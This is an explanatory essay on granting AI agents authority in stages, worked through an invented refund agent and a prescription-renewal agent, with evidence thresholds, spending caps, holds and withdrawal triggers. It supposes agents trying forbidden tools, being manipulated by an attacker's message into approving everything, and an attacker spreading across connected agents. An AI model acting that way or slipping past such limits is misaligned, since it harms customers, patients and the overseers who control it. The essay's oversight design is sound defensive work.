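IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, adapts Feng and colleagues' levels in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At one level, an agent works alone but needs approval for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, which is useful because someone who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

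### An illustration: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, and its clerks would refuse about 5% of them. The shop wants an agent to take over from the clerks. The shop counts an error as serious if the agent pays a refund that a careful clerk with the same records would have refused. Wrongly refusing a refund is a lesser error because the customer can appeal.

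Before the agent starts, engineers write a few fixed rules into the payment software, where the agent cannot change them. At every step, a refund cannot exceed what the customer paid or $2,000, whichever is less, and it can go only to the card used to pay for the order.

| Step | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Fallback | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Records decisions that nobody carries out | 30,000 cases without a serious error | Clerks, who still decide every case | A serious error, or an attempt to use a forbidden tool |
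| Advice | Recommends a decision to a clerk | Clerks catch at least 90% of planted errors | Clerks decide without the recommendation | Clerks catch fewer than 90% |
| Capped authority | Pays refunds of up to $50 after a one-day hold | 30,000 payments without a serious error, and a practice handover to the clerks | Clerks take over, and refunds wait | A serious error, an untested change, or total payments reaching the daily cap |
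| Full authority | Pays refunds of up to $2,000, with a seven-day hold on large ones | None, but approval lapses after a year unless the record is still good | The $50 limit returns, and clerks decide the rest | As above, or a sudden rise in suspicious requests |

#### Shadow running and advice

By the rule of three, 30,000 cases without a serious error support a serious-error rate no higher than 1 in 10,000. This shop takes three months to handle that many cases. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still make at least one serious error in 30,000 cases about a quarter of the time. Repeating the test until an agent passes would not show that it meets the requirement, because a bad agent would also pass eventually.

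The result depends on the mix of requests too. The agent can make a serious error only on a request that deserves refusal, and the 30,000 cases include about 1,500 of those:

limit for each bad request: 3 ÷ 1,500 = 1 in 500

limit for all requests: 1/500 × 5% = 1 in 10,000

If fraudsters heard about the agent and the share of bad requests doubled to 10%, the second limit would rise to 1 in 5,000, even if the agent was just as good at spotting them. In Shajari's terms, the old evidence would still be valid but would no longer fully apply. This is why a sudden rise in suspicious requests is one of the triggers.

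The advice step mainly tests the clerks, who will still decide the larger refunds when the agent starts paying small ones. The shop inserts ten wrong recommendations a day, or about 300 a month, to see whether the clerks catch them, and cancels any payment that results. Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer than 14% of dangerous commands, would have failed this step badly. If the clerks fail, the shop can hide each recommendation until the clerk has recorded a decision.

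#### Capped authority

Suppose 6,000 of the monthly requests are for $50 or less, and the agent now pays these on its own. The shop needs a new record because customers may behave differently once they realize no person reads small requests. Collecting another 30,000 cases takes five months.

Checking a sample would be too slow, because if a clerk reviewed one payment in ten, the shop would need 50 months to collect 30,000 reviewed cases. The shop can instead use the warehouse's scans of returned goods to flag every refund whose goods have not arrived within three weeks, and have a clerk investigate those. The scans also meet Zhang and Zhang's condition, as long as the agent has no access to the warehouse system. Returned boxes can contain the wrong goods, so the shop still needs some spot checks.

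No amount of checking will cover the rarest failures. To support a limit of one in ten million, the shop would need 30 million clean cases, which would take 250 years. An attacker might find a message that makes the agent approve everything, for example, and the shop cannot show by testing that this will never happen. It can limit the cost instead. Suppose the payment software stops at $7,500 a day, holds each refund for one day, and staff notice a problem within three days:

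greatest loss = daily cap × (days to notice − days held) = $7,500 × (3 − 1) = $15,000

This limit holds however bad the agent's decisions are, as long as the payment software works and somebody notices in time. The shop can test both in advance. It also needs a limit per customer, so that one person cannot claim 100 refunds of $50.

In one scenario from the five countries' guidance, an attacker gets in through a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. Because the system relies on permissions it checked earlier, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's payment software should therefore check the agent's permission again for every refund.

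#### Full authority

A good record with small refunds is weak evidence about large ones, which attract more determined fraud. If only 500 requests a month are for more than $500, collecting 30,000 of them would take five years. The shop could instead keep recording the agent's recommendations on large requests while clerks decide them. After a year it would have 6,000 cases. If the agent made no errors in them, they would support an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on its error rate.

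That could be good enough. At that rate, the agent would make at most about three serious errors a year on large refunds, costing no more than $6,000. If a clerk needs five minutes per request, deciding the requests by hand takes 500 hours a year, which probably costs more. The estimate assumes that next year's requests resemble this year's, but a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again, so the shop should keep a daily cap and the seven-day hold. Full authority here means that no person approves individual refunds, but the other limits stay.

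The fallback also needs upkeep. If the shop sends a random 5% of requests to clerks, or 500 a month, the clerks stay in practice and the shop can compare their decisions with the agent's. The clerks could not suddenly handle all 10,000 requests a month, but most refunds can wait a week or two while the shop finds more staff.

The decision to move the agent to the next stage should rest with someone other than the manager whose budget benefits. That could be the finance department or an outside body like the one Feng and colleagues propose.

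### If the agent renews prescriptions

Suppose instead that the agent handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month for a clinic network. One serious error in 10,000 would put a patient in danger every month, on average. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, the network would need 300,000 renewals without a serious error, which would take two and a half years. If it followed Utah in judging each group of drugs separately and had nine groups of equal size, it would need more than 22 years. The network would have to rely heavily on fixed rules, such as refusing any renewal when the patient's record shows a newer dose.

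The network's evidence would also be weaker than the shop's. The shop learns within weeks whether goods were returned, but the network, like Utah, would have to rely on doctors' judgments of each renewal. A patient harmed by a wrong dose might blame the illness.

A spending cap has no close equivalent for prescriptions, because the harm from many small medication errors doesn't add up to one predictable total. The network can limit which drugs are covered, how many patients are included and how many days each supply lasts. A wrong 30-day renewal leaves less time for harm than a wrong 90-day one.

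A renewal can be reversed only until the patient takes the first pill. But if patients ask for renewals a week before they run out, the network can hold each one for two days without anyone missing a dose, while a doctor checks the unusual cases.

Stopping the agent is also less safe here, because a patient who suddenly stops taking some heart drugs can become seriously ill, while a late refund is only annoying. The fallback therefore has to work within days. At three minutes per renewal, 10,000 renewals a month would take 500 hours, so the network would need about three full-time doctors ready to step in. If it can't arrange that, it should give the agent fewer patients.

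The network should also have more sensitive triggers for withdrawing authority than the shop. It should act on near misses, such as a missed drug interaction that a pharmacist catches, before anyone is hurt. The shop can wait for one serious error because it has limited the harm such an error can do.

The shop can reasonably judge its own agent, because the shop bears most of the loss from wrong payments. With prescription renewals, the patient bears the harm from mistakes, so an outside regulator should decide when the agent moves up a step. For blood thinners and other drugs where a small mistake can kill, the regulator might reasonably keep the agent at the advice step for years.
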